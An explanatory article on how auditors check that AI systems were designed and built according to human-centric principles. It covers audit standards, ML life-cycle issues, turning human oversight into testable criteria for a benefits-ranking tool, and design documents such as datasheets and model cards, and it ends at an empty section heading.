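# Auditing how AI systems are designed and developed: the evidence that human-centric principles were followed

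## What an audit of software development is, and what AI changes

An audit of AI development is an independent examination of how an organisation conceived, built, tested and changed an AI system. The auditor compares the developers' work with principles or rules set beforehand, and reports where it met them and where it fell short. Many of these principles are now "human-centric", which roughly means that the system should serve people and leave them in control. A buyer, a regulator or the organisation's own board may want an audit because they did not watch the work and can learn little about it from the finished system.

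AI auditing grew out of the auditing of ordinary software. Japan's government first issued standards for auditing computer systems in January 1985. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published the current edition, *システム監査基準* (System Audit Standards), in 2023 and gave the growth of AI as one reason for the rewrite. The vocabulary of software auditing carries over to AI almost unchanged, but the methods carry over less well because they depend on people having written down what the software does.

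### The basic vocabulary

A *criterion* is a requirement precise enough that evidence can show whether the organisation met it. "Someone other than the programmer reviewed each change before release" qualifies, but "The team tested the software thoroughly" is too vague, because nobody could agree on what would refute it. NASA's *Basics of Software Auditing*, a guide to checking software projects against set rules, recommends settling the criteria before a project starts. The team then knows what it has to follow, and the auditor only has to look for signs that the team followed it.

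*Audit evidence* is anything an auditor bases a conclusion on, such as records, statements, test results and direct observations. The auditor writes a *finding* when the evidence shows that a criterion was not met, or when there is no evidence that it was. NASA's auditors call a finding major if a process has broken down completely or if many small lapses point to a systemic fault, and minor if one isolated part of a requirement was not met. METI's standards give the auditor more discretion and do not require every weakness to be reported. The auditor estimates how much risk remains after the organisation's existing safeguards and uses that estimate to decide whether to demand a correction, though the report should normally include any key safeguard that is plainly inadequate.

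*Assurance* is justified confidence in a claim, given to people who rely on it. METI's standards describe three parties to an assurance audit: those responsible for the work, the auditor, and the people who will use the result. The auditor decides the scope. Advisory work involves only an adviser and a client, who agree on the scope. Companies call both kinds of work an "audit", so an outsider reading a report on an AI system needs to find out who set the scope.

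Under the Japanese standards, an *independent* auditor must be impartial and must also look impartial to a third party. An auditor whose department is in the same chain of command as the audited work does not look impartial, however honest the person is. NASA likewise excludes anyone who took part in the work. Neither text requires an outside firm, so an internal audit department can qualify. METI also warns that an auditor who later helps to draw up or carry out the repair plan is no longer independent of that plan.

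A *product audit* examines the finished system's properties and behaviour, while a *process audit* examines how people designed, built and managed it. Passing one does not guarantee passing the other, because a disciplined team can still build a bad product and a careless team can build a good one by luck. Process audits often extend to the organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews by which it controls its work. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), now in its fourth edition, provides general guidance for these wider audits.

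### How a conventional software audit works

IEEE 1028, the standard for software reviews and audits published by the engineers' association IEEE (2008), defines an audit as an independent examination of software products or processes to judge whether they comply with specifications, standards, contracts or other criteria. The standard also covers management reviews, technical reviews, inspections and walk-throughs. Unlike a technical reviewer, who judges the quality of the work, an auditor judges whether it complies, and can pass a poorly written program that meets its specification.

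IEEE 1028 uses "software product" broadly. It lists 32 examples of things an auditor might examine, most of them documents, such as contracts, requests for proposals, specifications, designs, installation and maintenance plans, backup and disaster plans, user manuals, customer complaints and reports of anomalies. The list also includes data, test data and the delivered media. The standard covers how to conduct an audit, but not when an organisation needs one or what should happen to the results. IEEE made the standard inactive in November 2019, and nobody maintains it now.

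A typical audit under NASA's guide starts with a notice to the project, two weeks to 30 days ahead, that names the scope and the governing documents. The auditors read records, interview staff and watch work in progress. The auditors, not the project team, choose which records to examine. For example, if the project's procedure requires certain fields and signatures on every problem report, the auditors pull some reports from the repository and check for them. After the audit report arrives, the team answers each finding with a cause, a quick correction and a plan to prevent a recurrence. The auditors later check whether the plan worked.

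The checks follow the software's life cycle. The standard ISO/IEC 12207 has given engineers a common framework for that cycle since the 1990s, and IEEE/EIA's *Industry Implementation of International Standard ISO/IEC 12207* (1998) gave practical guidance on the standard. To see what the auditor looks for at each stage, suppose a hospital commissions a program that checks prescriptions, and one requirement is that the program must refuse any order above the drug's maximum daily dose.

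At the requirements stage, the auditor checks that someone with authority approved this sentence, that pharmacists had a say in it, and that a test could show whether the program meets it. The design should name the component that enforces the limit and say where the dose table is stored. In the code, the auditor looks for the comparison with the limit and for a record that a second programmer reviewed it. The test file should contain an order just above the limit, a dated result, and the version of the program that produced it. At release, the auditor checks whether the hospital runs the same version that passed, and who approved it. Change control covers everything after release. If the manufacturer lowers the maximum dose, the records should show who requested the change, approved it and edited the table, and which tests they ran again.

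These checks rely on *traceability*, the ability to follow a requirement through design, code and test to the released product, and back again. Teams often record it in a table with one row per requirement. An auditor can trace forwards to find requirements that nobody built or tested, and backwards to find code that nobody asked for. If the "test" cell for a requirement is empty, the auditor has a clear finding.

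All of this depends on the dose limit being written as a rule in both the requirement and the code, so that a person can read and compare the two.

### How much evidence is enough

Under the rule on evidence in Standard 8 of METI's text, auditors work in two rounds. In the preliminary round, they use documents and conversations to learn what the system and the organisation look like. In the main round, they gather "sufficient and appropriate" evidence for a conclusion. "Sufficient" refers to quantity, and "appropriate" means that the evidence is relevant to the point at issue and carries weight as proof. In an audit of this year's version of a system, a signed test log for last year's version isn't relevant, however strong it is as proof, and a manager's assurance that this year's version passed is relevant but proves little.

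Interviews alone therefore do not meet the rule. The auditor has to back up what people say with documents, compare records with the actual items, watch how staff operate the system, run tests, or analyse the data in detail. The auditor must also keep working papers that would let another competent auditor repeat the steps and get the same result.

Agile development makes this somewhat harder because teams build in short cycles, talk a great deal and write few formal documents. NASA's guide repeats an auditors' maxim, "if it's not written down, it never happened", but an auditor who applied it to signed specifications alone would fail many agile teams that had done careful work. METI asks auditors to learn which documents the team's method produces, and when, and to take evidence that suits the method. They should also check that the developers have working rules for sharing information,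 so that evidence exists when the auditor needs it. For the prescription program, the evidence might be the history of a task on the team's planning board, the comments on a code change and the automated test results. This evidence takes a different form but must meet the same standard of proof. METI does not specify which substitutes are good enough and leaves detailed methods to guidelines from private bodies.

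The main professional framework, ISACA's IT Audit Framework, has moved in the same direction. ISACA, an association with more than 195,000 members in IT audit, security and related fields, released the fifth edition in 2026, the first update since 2020. The new edition adds guidance on auditing AI and machine learning, on agile auditing, and on continuous assurance, in which automated checks keep running between audits. ISACA also updated a companion guide on choosing samples of records. Auditors who hold ISACA's CISA certificate must follow the framework, according to its *ITAF Updates Reflect Evolving Emerging Technology Landscape*, so the requirement applies whatever their employer prefers.

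In *Why ITAF 5 Matters*, Mary Carmichael, the framework's lead developer, wants auditors to look beyond the systems an organisation controls to its cloud providers and other suppliers, and to test whole sets of transactions instead of samples. Carmichael also sees the central question moving from "Did we follow the process?" to "Can we stand behind the outcome?" That goes a little too far for an audit of development, because an auditor cannot tell from the outcome whether the developers kept their commitments along the way. Carmichael also hopes that auditors will advise earlier, before the big technology decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with their independence. METI permits auditors to give advice but forbids them to take on a manager's responsibilities, and an auditor who helped to choose a model will struggle to look impartial about it a year later.

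### What machine learning changes

Suppose the hospital now also wants warnings about prescriptions in which every dose is within its limit but the combination of drugs could harm the patient. Nobody can write a complete rule for this, so the developers collect several years of past orders and ask pharmacists to label each one safe or dangerous. They then choose a type of model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

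The standard for this kind of work is ISO/IEC 5338, which covers the life cycle of AI systems. It was published on 20 December 2023, according to METI's *New International Standard for AI Management Systems Published* (2024), and India has since adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). The standard extends the older software life cycle. It leaves some processes unchanged, adds AI-specific advice to many, and introduces three new ones: acquiring knowledge about the problem, engineering the data, and validating the model continuously after release. The ordinary parts of an AI system, such as its databases and screens, still fall under the old standards, and an auditor can check them as before.

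An auditor who opens the hospital's code will find a training script and a call to a standard library, but the rule that decides which orders look dangerous is in the model's parameters. ISO/IEC 5338 notes that even where a person can read the parameters, judging whether they are correct is typically very difficult, because an automated procedure arrived at them and no programmer reasoned through the steps. The standard retells a well-known case of a model trained to recognise wolves. Every wolf picture in the training data was taken in winter, and the model had learned to detect snow. Even a perfect code review would have missed this, but testing the model on pictures from a different source would have exposed it, so an AI auditor asks where the test data came from as well as what score the model got.

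**The specification is incomplete.** The dose limit was exact, so a single wrong answer broke it. A learned model gets a statistical target, such as the standard's own example of telling cats from dogs in 90 per cent of daytime photographs showing the whole animal. An auditor needs to examine the target's measure, threshold and conditions of use. The choice of measure matters most. If 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, a model that never warns anybody is still 98 per cent accurate. Even with a sensible measure, an overall score can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of patients, so the standard also calls for fairness measures. The specification should also state how far the system may act without a person, and which of its settings or decisions a person can change.

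Requirements also change during development. AI teams often specify, build a prototype and specify again, and the standard treats this as normal. However, a team can abuse this flexibility by lowering the threshold after seeing a disappointing result, which a fixed specification would prevent. The auditor therefore needs dated versions of the requirement and the reason for each change.

**AI developers work by experiment.** They try many combinations of data, model type and settings, and keep what works. Progress is hard to predict, and counting lines of code does not measure it. Developers often prepare data with manual steps and throwaway scripts, which makes the preparation hard to repeat. ISO/IEC 5338 recommends documenting experiments, mainly to avoid repeating them. Auditors can also use these records to learn from the rejected versions what the team knew when it chose the one it released.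 For example, if the team rejected a version that worked better for elderly patients in favor of a faster one, only the experiment records will show that.

The order of events also matters. The standard separates validation data, which the team uses to pick the best of several candidate models, from test data, which it uses to judge the final choice. A team that consults the test data while it is still choosing will get an inflated score, and the final report would not show that this had happened.

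**The system changes after release.** When new drugs come on the market, the orders reaching the model stop resembling those in its training data, which is called *data drift*. When doctors revise their view of which drug combinations are dangerous, the right answers change, which is called *concept drift*. The usual remedy for both is to retrain the model on newer data. Retraining can alter what the system does to patients without any change to the code, so a change-control procedure that covers only the code would miss the change. Under ISO/IEC 5338, the organisation logs validation results after release and uses them to decide whether to retrain. Where a model learns continuously with no person involved, the standard recommends automatically returning to an earlier version once performance crosses a set threshold.

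Version numbers are also less informative for learning systems because, according to the standard, several installed copies of the same configuration can behave differently. An audit conclusion about a learning system therefore has to name a model and a date, and it becomes outdated sooner than one about ordinary software.

**Parts of the system come from elsewhere.** Ordinary software also has suppliers, but its buyer can at least test a purchased component against a specification. With AI, separate organisations may own the data, the model and the computers it runs on, and contracts for datasets are hard to write because there is no settled way to define an acceptable dataset. Developers also save effort through transfer learning, which means taking a model that someone else trained and training it a little further. If the hospital's supplier did this, an auditor could find complete records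 of the last few weeks of training and none of the earlier training. How much more the auditor can learn depends largely on what the supplier's contract with the original developer allows.

The same standard partly addresses these problems. It requires an organisation whose AI system bears on safety to keep an audit trail covering where the data came from, how the team checked its sources, the risk analysis and the decisions taken, and it recommends the same for other systems. It also requires an audit strategy as part of development, and suggests storing each of the system's past decisions with a reference to the model that made it and a record of how that model was produced. The standard advises managing each model together with its training data, so that others can trace and repeat the work. But datasets are large and usually stored separately from the code, and teams may keep old versions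 for less time than they keep old code. Privacy rules can also require them to delete data. A team may therefore have lawfully destroyed the best evidence of what its model learned from.

ISO/IEC 5338 is a standard for developers, and it makes an uneven set of audit criteria. Much of its AI-specific advice tells organisations what they "should consider", which a company could satisfy with a memo. Its annex compares the life cycle with a published collection of AI projects. In several of them, a model had to reach a set accuracy before it went into use. The comparison found no example of validation, the step that checks whether the system in use meets the needs of the people it is for. Validation matters most to anyone auditing for human-centric principles. The comparison covers only published cases, not the whole industry.

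The table below sets the conventional objects of an audit beside the additions for AI, most of which follow from ISO/IEC 5338.

| Audit object | In a conventional software audit | What an AI audit adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Approved, testable statements of what the program must do | Measure, threshold and conditions of use for the model; fairness measures; how far the system may act alone and what a person can change |
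| Design | The component that carries out each requirement | Reasons for choosing this type of model, including how well people can explain its outputs |
| Code | Agreement with the design; review by a second programmer | Review of data-preparation and training scripts, with separate evidence about the learned parameters |
| Data | Test data and the data the program handles | Origin, ownership, processing history, labelling, gaps and bias of the training data; protection against tampering |
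| Tests | Pass or fail for each requirement | Statistical results on data that played no part in training or in choosing the model, preferably from another source |
| Project records | Plans, review minutes, problem reports | Records of experiments, including rejected models, and dated reasons for key decisions |
| Release | Proof that the running version is the approved one | A link from the running model to its training data, settings and test results; a check on any conversion to another format |
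| Change control | Request, approval and repeated tests for each change | The same for each retraining; monitoring for drift; a working way back to an earlier model |
| Suppliers | Contracts and acceptance of delivered software | Rights to bought data; development records for models trained elsewhere; agreement on who monitors the system in use |

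## Turning a human-centric principle into requirements an auditor can check

People use "human-centric" to mean at least three things: an ethical principle, a method of design, and a set of arrangements for human control. Almost any developer can therefore claim to be human-centric, even though a team can do well on one of these and badly on another. An auditor has to find out which of them the developers promised before looking at any evidence.

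### What people mean by "human-centric"

As an ethical principle, "human-centric" means that AI should serve people and respect their dignity and rights. Two texts made this official policy in 2019. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which start from fundamental rights and derive seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. Japan's government issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which are based on the values of dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

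Companies in Japan now work from a longer text, the AI Guidelines for Business. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. It was still the latest in August, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI law. Following the guidelines is voluntary. But the AI law itself contains no penalties and few provisions aimed directly at companies, so the lawyers warn clients not to assume they can ignore the guidelines.

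"Human-centric" is the first of the guidelines' ten principles and the foundation for the rest. Companies should at least not violate the rights that the constitution or international norms protect, and they should use AI to extend what people can do. The guidelines develop the principle under six headings: dignity and autonomy, manipulation, disinformation, inclusion, support for users, and sustainability. Some of the wording is already close to a criterion. For example, companies should not build a system for the purpose of manipulating people's decisions, and an auditor can search the planning documents for signs of that purpose. The auditor has much less to search for when the requirement is "Respect human dignity."

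The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026), an annex meant to help with the "how", includes a table of the extra points that matter for developers, providers and business users under each principle. Developers have three points under safety and two under fairness, but under "human-centric" there is only a dash for all three groups. According to a note, the general principle still applies where there is a dash, but the table doesn't specify what it means for developers in particular. The accompanying checklists don't settle this either, because the ministries expect each company to adapt them to its own business.

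The design method is much more concrete. In human-centred design, as described in ISO 9241-210 (current edition 2019), the team bases its work on an explicit understanding of the users, their tasks and their surroundings. It involves users throughout, revises the design based on their evaluations, repeats the process as needed, considers the whole user experience, and includes people with different skills. The work consists of four activities: studying the context of use, specifying what users need, producing a design, and evaluating it against those needs. An auditor can check this fairly easily, for example by asking for the record of a user test and the design change that followed. Under the standard, teams also consider other people the design affects, but most of the work is with users, and a person whose loan application a system scores may never use that system.

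*Human oversight* means arrangements that let a person understand, question, overrule or stop an AI system. The EU's expert group described three forms. A human "in the loop" can step in on every decision. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. A human "in command" decides whether and when to use the system.

Japan's guidelines divide human oversight among several principles. Safety covers people's ability to control an AI system. In the Japanese text from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, fairness covers both the use of human judgement at the right moment and protection against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The general warning about depending too heavily on AI appears under "human-centric". An auditor who tested only the items under that label would miss most of the controls.

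A system can be human-centric in one sense and fail in another. A company could follow ISO 9241-210 when designing a gambling app, testing every screen with players until nobody finds it confusing, and end up with a product that is very good at keeping people betting. A car's automatic emergency brake protects people, but it acts before the driver could approve it. Border officers might have full power to overrule a tool that picks out travellers by ethnic origin, but the tool would still violate the travellers' rights.

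### Agreeing on what the audit will prove

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), by a study group at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, uses the term "proof proposition" for what an audit sets out to establish. It gives five examples that raise special problems for AI: fairness, transparency, safety, security and privacy. Each comes with questions, such as whether the system halts properly when something goes wrong. Human-centricity isn't one of the five, and it would be awkward to add because it combines several propositions.

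The group wants the parties to agree on a definition of fairness before the work starts, because treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike are different goals, and a system that achieves one may not achieve the other. The parties also need to agree beforehand whether the auditor will examine the system or the organisation's internal controls, because someone who expected an audit of the system will not be satisfied with an audit of the controls. For the same reason, they need to agree on the proposition as a whole.

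To show the problem, the group imagined an audit of an AI service that makes hiring decisions from application forms and interview recordings. The auditor can confirm that certain measures fall within thresholds set in advance, and that the results fit a definition of fairness that the auditor and the management chose. The auditor cannot confirm that the AI is always right or has eliminated bias, though the public might expect the audit to do so. The accuracy figures are also incomplete, because the employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have done in the job.

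If the auditor and the client agree on the definition between themselves, they can choose an easy one, and the job applicants have no say. METI's standards, as described earlier, leave the scope of an assurance audit to the auditor. This fits with the Tokyo group's advice only if "agreement" means that both sides understand the proposition, not that the client can veto a demanding one. A careful auditor would also print the exact proposition at the top of the report.

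Suppose a disability-benefits office has more claims than it can handle promptly, so it buys an AI tool that reads the forms and medical reports and ranks urgent and well-supported claims first. The supplier promises that "the caseworker keeps the final say". This might mean that the office has a policy to that effect, that the software has a button for changing the ranking, or that caseworkers actually notice and correct wrong rankings. A document proves that the policy exists, and a ten-minute demonstration shows that the button works. To find out whether caseworkers notice mistakes, someone has to give them claims that are ranked wrongly and check whether they correct the ranking. If the office has shown only its policy, it hasn't proved a public claim that its staff catch the tool's errors.

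### Three methods for getting from values to requirements

**IEEE 7000**, a standard that IEEE published in 2021 for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, starts the furthest back. For the benefits tool, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The team describes how the office will use the tool and lists everyone it affects, including people who will never see it. Besides caseworkers, this means claimants, the relatives who look after them, and the doctors who write the reports.
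2. The team asks these people, or others who can speak for them, what good and harm they expect, what the tool might do to people's character, and what duties the office has. The questions come from three traditions in ethics: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. A claimant might talk about waiting months without income. A caseworker might worry about becoming a clerk who confirms whatever the machine suggests.
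3. The team groups the answers into values, puts them in order of priority, and gets the management to commit itself to them. The caseworker's worry might end up under "professional judgement".
4. The team turns each value into *ethical value requirements*, such as "a caseworker can change any claim's place in the queue, and does so on the basis of their own assessment". More detailed requirements for the software and for the office follow from these.
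5. During design, the team asks what could defeat each requirement, such as time pressure or habit, and adds something to counter it.

The team records all of this as it goes. If the records are good, an auditor can trace a feature on the caseworker's screen back to the worry that prompted it. Software auditors look for the same traceability between a requirement and a test. But the standard prescribes a process and leaves the values and thresholds to the team, so two teams could both follow it honestly and end up with different requirements for the same tool.

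*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg, Taddeo and colleagues, 2022) is more like an auditor's checklist, with 40 review items covering an AI system's life from design to retirement. Each item has a person who must answer for it, such as the project manager or the data scientist, and most call for supporting evidence. *capAI* was written for the draft of the EU's AI Act, so following it does not show compliance with the Act as later adopted.

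Nine of the items belong to the design stage. The organisation must define its values, publish them, explain them to its staff, set up a way to enforce them and name the person responsible. The project manager then documents the system's objectives, assesses the planned use against the values, sets performance criteria and considers the environmental impact. Floridi and colleagues want the criteria for success set before anyone writes software, so that nobody can adjust them to fit a poor result. Later items require checks on whether the model meets these criteria in training, in testing and in live use. This is probably the most useful part of the procedure for an auditor.

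The weak point is that the organisation picks its own values, and none of the nine design items requires the team to talk to the people the system will affect. For several items, a "short description" counts as supporting information. The benefits office could choose "efficiency" as its leading value, describe it in two sentences, and pass the design stage without meeting a claimant.

**AI Verify**, a testing framework that Singapore's government launched in 2022, lists the kinds of evidence that would show a company followed each of eleven principles, including human agency and oversight. It breaks each principle into outcomes and then into *process checks*, which are questions about what the company did, each with the kind of proof that would support a "yes". One oversight check covers whether the people who supervise the system have the training and information to do so, and the proof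 is mostly documents. The company answers the questions itself unless it brings in someone from outside.

AI Verify also includes technical tests of the model itself, but these cover fairness, explainability and robustness. It assesses human oversight through process checks only. A benefits office could therefore produce training slides, attendance lists and a manual, and answer "yes" to every oversight check, without anyone having watched a caseworker disagree with the tool. The framework also doesn't set a pass mark for ethics.

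These methods work better together than alone. IEEE 7000 is the best of the three for finding out what matters to people, capAI for setting who is responsible for it and when, and AI Verify for attaching proof to each answer. None of them specifies how many wrong rankings the benefits office's caseworkers have to catch.

### "The caseworker keeps the final say", in five criteria

Suppose the tool proposes a place in the queue for each new claim every morning, and a caseworker confirms or changes it. Later, a caseworker decides the claim. The auditor and the office might turn the promise into the following requirements. The thresholds are invented, and a real office would have to justify its own.

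| Criterion | Threshold | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A caseworker decides every claim | No award or refusal in the past year without a named caseworker's decision | The complete decision log; access settings; the auditor's own attempt to issue a decision without a caseworker |
| The caseworker forms a view before seeing the tool's | For claims that the tool puts in the bottom fifth, a written reason that predates the display of the rank in 95% of sampled files | Time-stamped screen records; the reasons themselves, which the auditor reads for content |
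| Caseworkers catch wrong rankings | They correct at least 80% of deliberately inserted wrong rankings and change no more than 10% of correct ones | A test plan dated before the test; the inserted claims; the result for each claim |
| Disagreeing with the tool costs the caseworker nothing | Changing a rank takes at most a minute longer than accepting it; no target or appraisal counts changes against staff | Timed observation; appraisal rules; private interviews with caseworkers |
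| The office can manage without the tool | A team leader can switch it off within an hour, and staff then take claims in order of arrival; two drills a year | Records of the drills; one drill that the auditor watches |

A footnote in Japan's guidelines is the source of the rule about forming a view first. In it, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications suggests that people who approve an AI's judgement should work out their own reasons for approving it beforehand and be trained in the AI's limitations. In version 1.1, in March 2025, the ministries added the points about training and about protecting human judgement from bias, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. If caseworkers at the benefits office wrote a reason for every claim before seeing its rank, they would use up much of the time the tool saves, so the table limits the rule to the claims at the bottom of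 the queue, where a mistake does the most harm.

The 80 per cent test needs the most care because "wrong ranking" is vague. One workable definition is a case where testers move a claim to the bottom fifth after two experienced assessors, working separately, have both put it in the top fifth. The testers should use altered copies of old claims, so that no real claimant waits longer because of the test. Caseworkers should know that tests take place, but not which claims are tests. The limit on changing correct rankings is needed because a caseworker could otherwise catch every error by moving every claim, which would make the review useless.

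The size of the test matters too. If the testers insert 20 wrong rankings and caseworkers catch 16, the score is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. If they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is at least 80 per cent, an office would need caseworkers to catch about 88 out of 100. These figures use a standard 95 per cent interval and treat the catches as independent, which understates the uncertainty if a few caseworkers handle most of the claims. The criterion has to specify before the test whether the 80 per cent threshold applies to the test score or to the true rate.

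There is no technical reason to choose 80 per cent rather than 95. If the office handles 20,000 claims a year and the tool badly misplaces one in 200, 100 people are affected. When caseworkers catch 80 per cent of these errors, 20 people with urgent claims still wait at the back of the queue. Somebody at the office has to decide whether that is acceptable, preferably after asking claimants, and sign the decision.

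The criteria also depend on one another. In an office that met only the first, caseworkers could click "confirm" on every case without checking it, which is a real risk given what experiments on human oversight have found. And if staff are marked down in their appraisals for slowing the queue, a good result in a test they know about is weak evidence of how they work on a normal day.

### Does this reduce a value to what can be counted?

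Many people who care about the principle will dislike the table because it turns a promise about human judgement and respect for someone who can no longer work into percentages and timings. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more generally that organisations under audit reshape their work so that auditors can check it, whether or not the work improves. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, if the benefits office trains its staff on last year's inserted errors, they will get better at spotting inserted errors but not necessarily real ones.

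An auditor can check a criterion that has no number in it, such as "A panel of claimants reviewed the design before the office bought the tool, and the office answered each of their objections in writing." The auditor can also judge whether the answers were serious. Floridi and colleagues regard numbers alone as insufficient for assessing an AI system, and describe the ethical part of the work as largely qualitative.

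Leaving the principle vague makes it easier to abuse. *capAI* describes two such abuses: "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does, and "bluewashing", in which it makes unsubstantiated ethical claims. The supplier of the benefits tool can claim for years, without risk, that "the caseworker keeps the final say" if nobody has written down what would show the claim to be false.

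The best reply, though, is that the criteria are necessary conditions for the value and don't define it. If caseworkers miss half of the inserted errors, they don't have the final say in any sense that matters to a claimant. If they catch 90 per cent, the auditor has ruled out only one way of breaking the promise. Goodhart's law still applies, so the testers should keep changing the kinds of error they insert and compare the results with real misrankings found on appeal.

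The objection does succeed against an audit report that concludes "this tool is human-centric". An office could meet all five criteria with a tool that claimants find humiliating, or with a form that people with poor eyesight can't fill in. It could also meet them without asking whether a machine should rank disabled people's claims. That question belongs to the planning stage, and external auditors of computer systems usually start work after development. The Institute for Future Initiatives considers this important enough that external audits may need to cover planning too. An auditor who examines that stage can check who raised the question, who answered it and on what grounds, but can't answer it for the public.

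## What design documents can prove

Before the benefits office bought its ranking tool, somebody should have asked whether a machine ought to rank disabled people's claims, and what would happen to a person it ranked wrongly. No test of the finished software can show whether anyone asked. Any evidence is in the documents people wrote while planning and building the tool. An auditor normally asks for these first for that reason, although they are also the easiest kind of evidence to produce after the fact.

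### Where the list of documents comes from

Much of what AI auditors now ask for goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. At the time, outsiders did most of the well-known audits of algorithms. They tested products after release, when people had already been harmed, and could see a system's outputs but not its training data or earlier versions. Raji and colleagues proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a system during development and compare the work with the company's declared AI principles. The team could then advise the company to abandon the project.

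They called the framework SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An "artifact" here is usually a document.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Clarify what the system is for and which principles apply; look at similar systems for likely harms | Product requirements and a statement of principles from the product team; an ethical review of the use case and a social impact assessment from the auditors |
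| Mapping | Find out who built what; interview engineers; start the failure analysis | Stakeholder map, map of the development process, engineering overview, review of the existing design history, report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Check which records exist and ask for the missing ones | The auditors' checklist; datasheets and model cards, ideally written by the product team during development |
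| Testing | Try to make the system fail in the ways the failure analysis predicted | Test results; a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles; agree on repairs with the engineers | Updated failure analysis, joint repair plan, algorithmic design history file, summary report |

The paper illustrates the process with an imaginary consultancy that has five AI principles and two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. During mapping, the auditors notice that the booth would fail people who smile differently, such as some autistic people and people from cultures with more formal habits in front of a camera. They then learn from the datasheet that 78 per cent of the faces in the training photographs belong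 to people aged 45 or under, and from the model card that a smile should not be treated as a sign of happiness. Testing confirms that the detector works less well for under-represented groups. The company could go ahead if the auditors and engineers retrain the model on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off by default and ask customers for permission before using it.

The other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that would have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues think the audit of this tool may end with the project stalled or cancelled.

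Both clients are invented, so the example shows how the documents fit together but not whether the method catches problems in a real company. The framework also sets no limit on how much better the detector may work for some groups than for others. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and warn that audits can turn into reputation management.

Later work has mostly extended the framework to other auditors and tools. *Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell wrote for the EU's data protection board, turns a similar set of documents into questions for inspectors. *AuditMAI* (2024) keeps the scoping step but aims to collect most of the evidence automatically. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the auditor reviews what the company submits and can then demand more documents or interviews. These approaches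 all require the company to cooperate. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) was done with only part of the social network's code and no access to its engineers, and its output included a list of dead ends.

### What each document should contain

The *use-case review* comes first and should record who is likely to be affected and how, whether the planned use fits the organisation's principles, and what the reviewers decided. Raji and colleagues want the reviewers to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. For the benefits tool, an auditor would look for claimants' objections in the minutes and for evidence that the reviewers could have rejected the planned use.

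The *social impact assessment* supplies the detail behind that review. It describes how the system could affect people's health, rights, income and way of life, and rates how severe each harm would be in this setting. A three-month delay does far more harm to someone without savings than to someone with them, so an assessment that lists "delay" without identifying who would wait is of little use.

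In SMACTR, a *stakeholder map* mainly lists people inside the company and what each of them contributed, so that the auditor knows whom to ask. An auditor of human-centric principles also needs a second map, of the people the system affects, including the claimants, their relatives and their doctors. When a company says it has a stakeholder map, the auditor should check which of the two it means.

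The *datasheet* describes the training or test data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its properties. Its questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. For the benefits tool, the answers should reveal which years of past claims the data includes, who judged them urgent, whether the claimants knew about this use, and which kinds of disability hardly appear. The questions discourage yes-or-no answers, which makes box-ticking harder.

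Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. The photo-booth example happens to illustrate this. Its datasheet lists the people in the training photographs as 85.8 per cent darker-skinned and 14.2 per cent lighter-skinned. They are celebrities, most of them light-skinned, so the two figures are almost certainly the wrong way round. A team that trusted the document would make the imbalance worse by trying to correct it, and an auditor would have to look at the photographs to notice the error.

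A *model card* describes a trained model in a page or two. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. An auditor needs the version and date to confirm that the card describes the model in use. The intended use section should also list uses that are out of scope. The paper's central idea was to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of those groups, such as older women.

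The *failure analysis*, or failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), is a standard tool of aerospace engineering. The team lists the ways a design could fail and the effect of each failure, then decides which to address first. One row for the benefits tool might record that the software can't read a handwritten medical report, so it treats the claim as poorly supported and sends a seriously ill person to the back of the queue. The row should also list a countermeasure and the person responsible for it.

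The *design history file* brings the other documents together. Makers of medical devices in the United States must keep one, with the requirements, reviews, tests and changes from every stage of development. Raji and colleagues propose a version for algorithms that would let someone reconstruct the key decisions afterwards. The most valuable entries for an auditor are the options the team rejected, because without them the auditor can't tell whether the team considered any alternatives. In a checklist, Galdon Clavell asks whether the developers considered people's rights when comparing the AI with other options, and why they gave up the previous way of working. The benefits office, for example, could have kept taking claims in order of arrival, or used a simple rule that moves terminally ill people to the front.

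### What developers write down in practice

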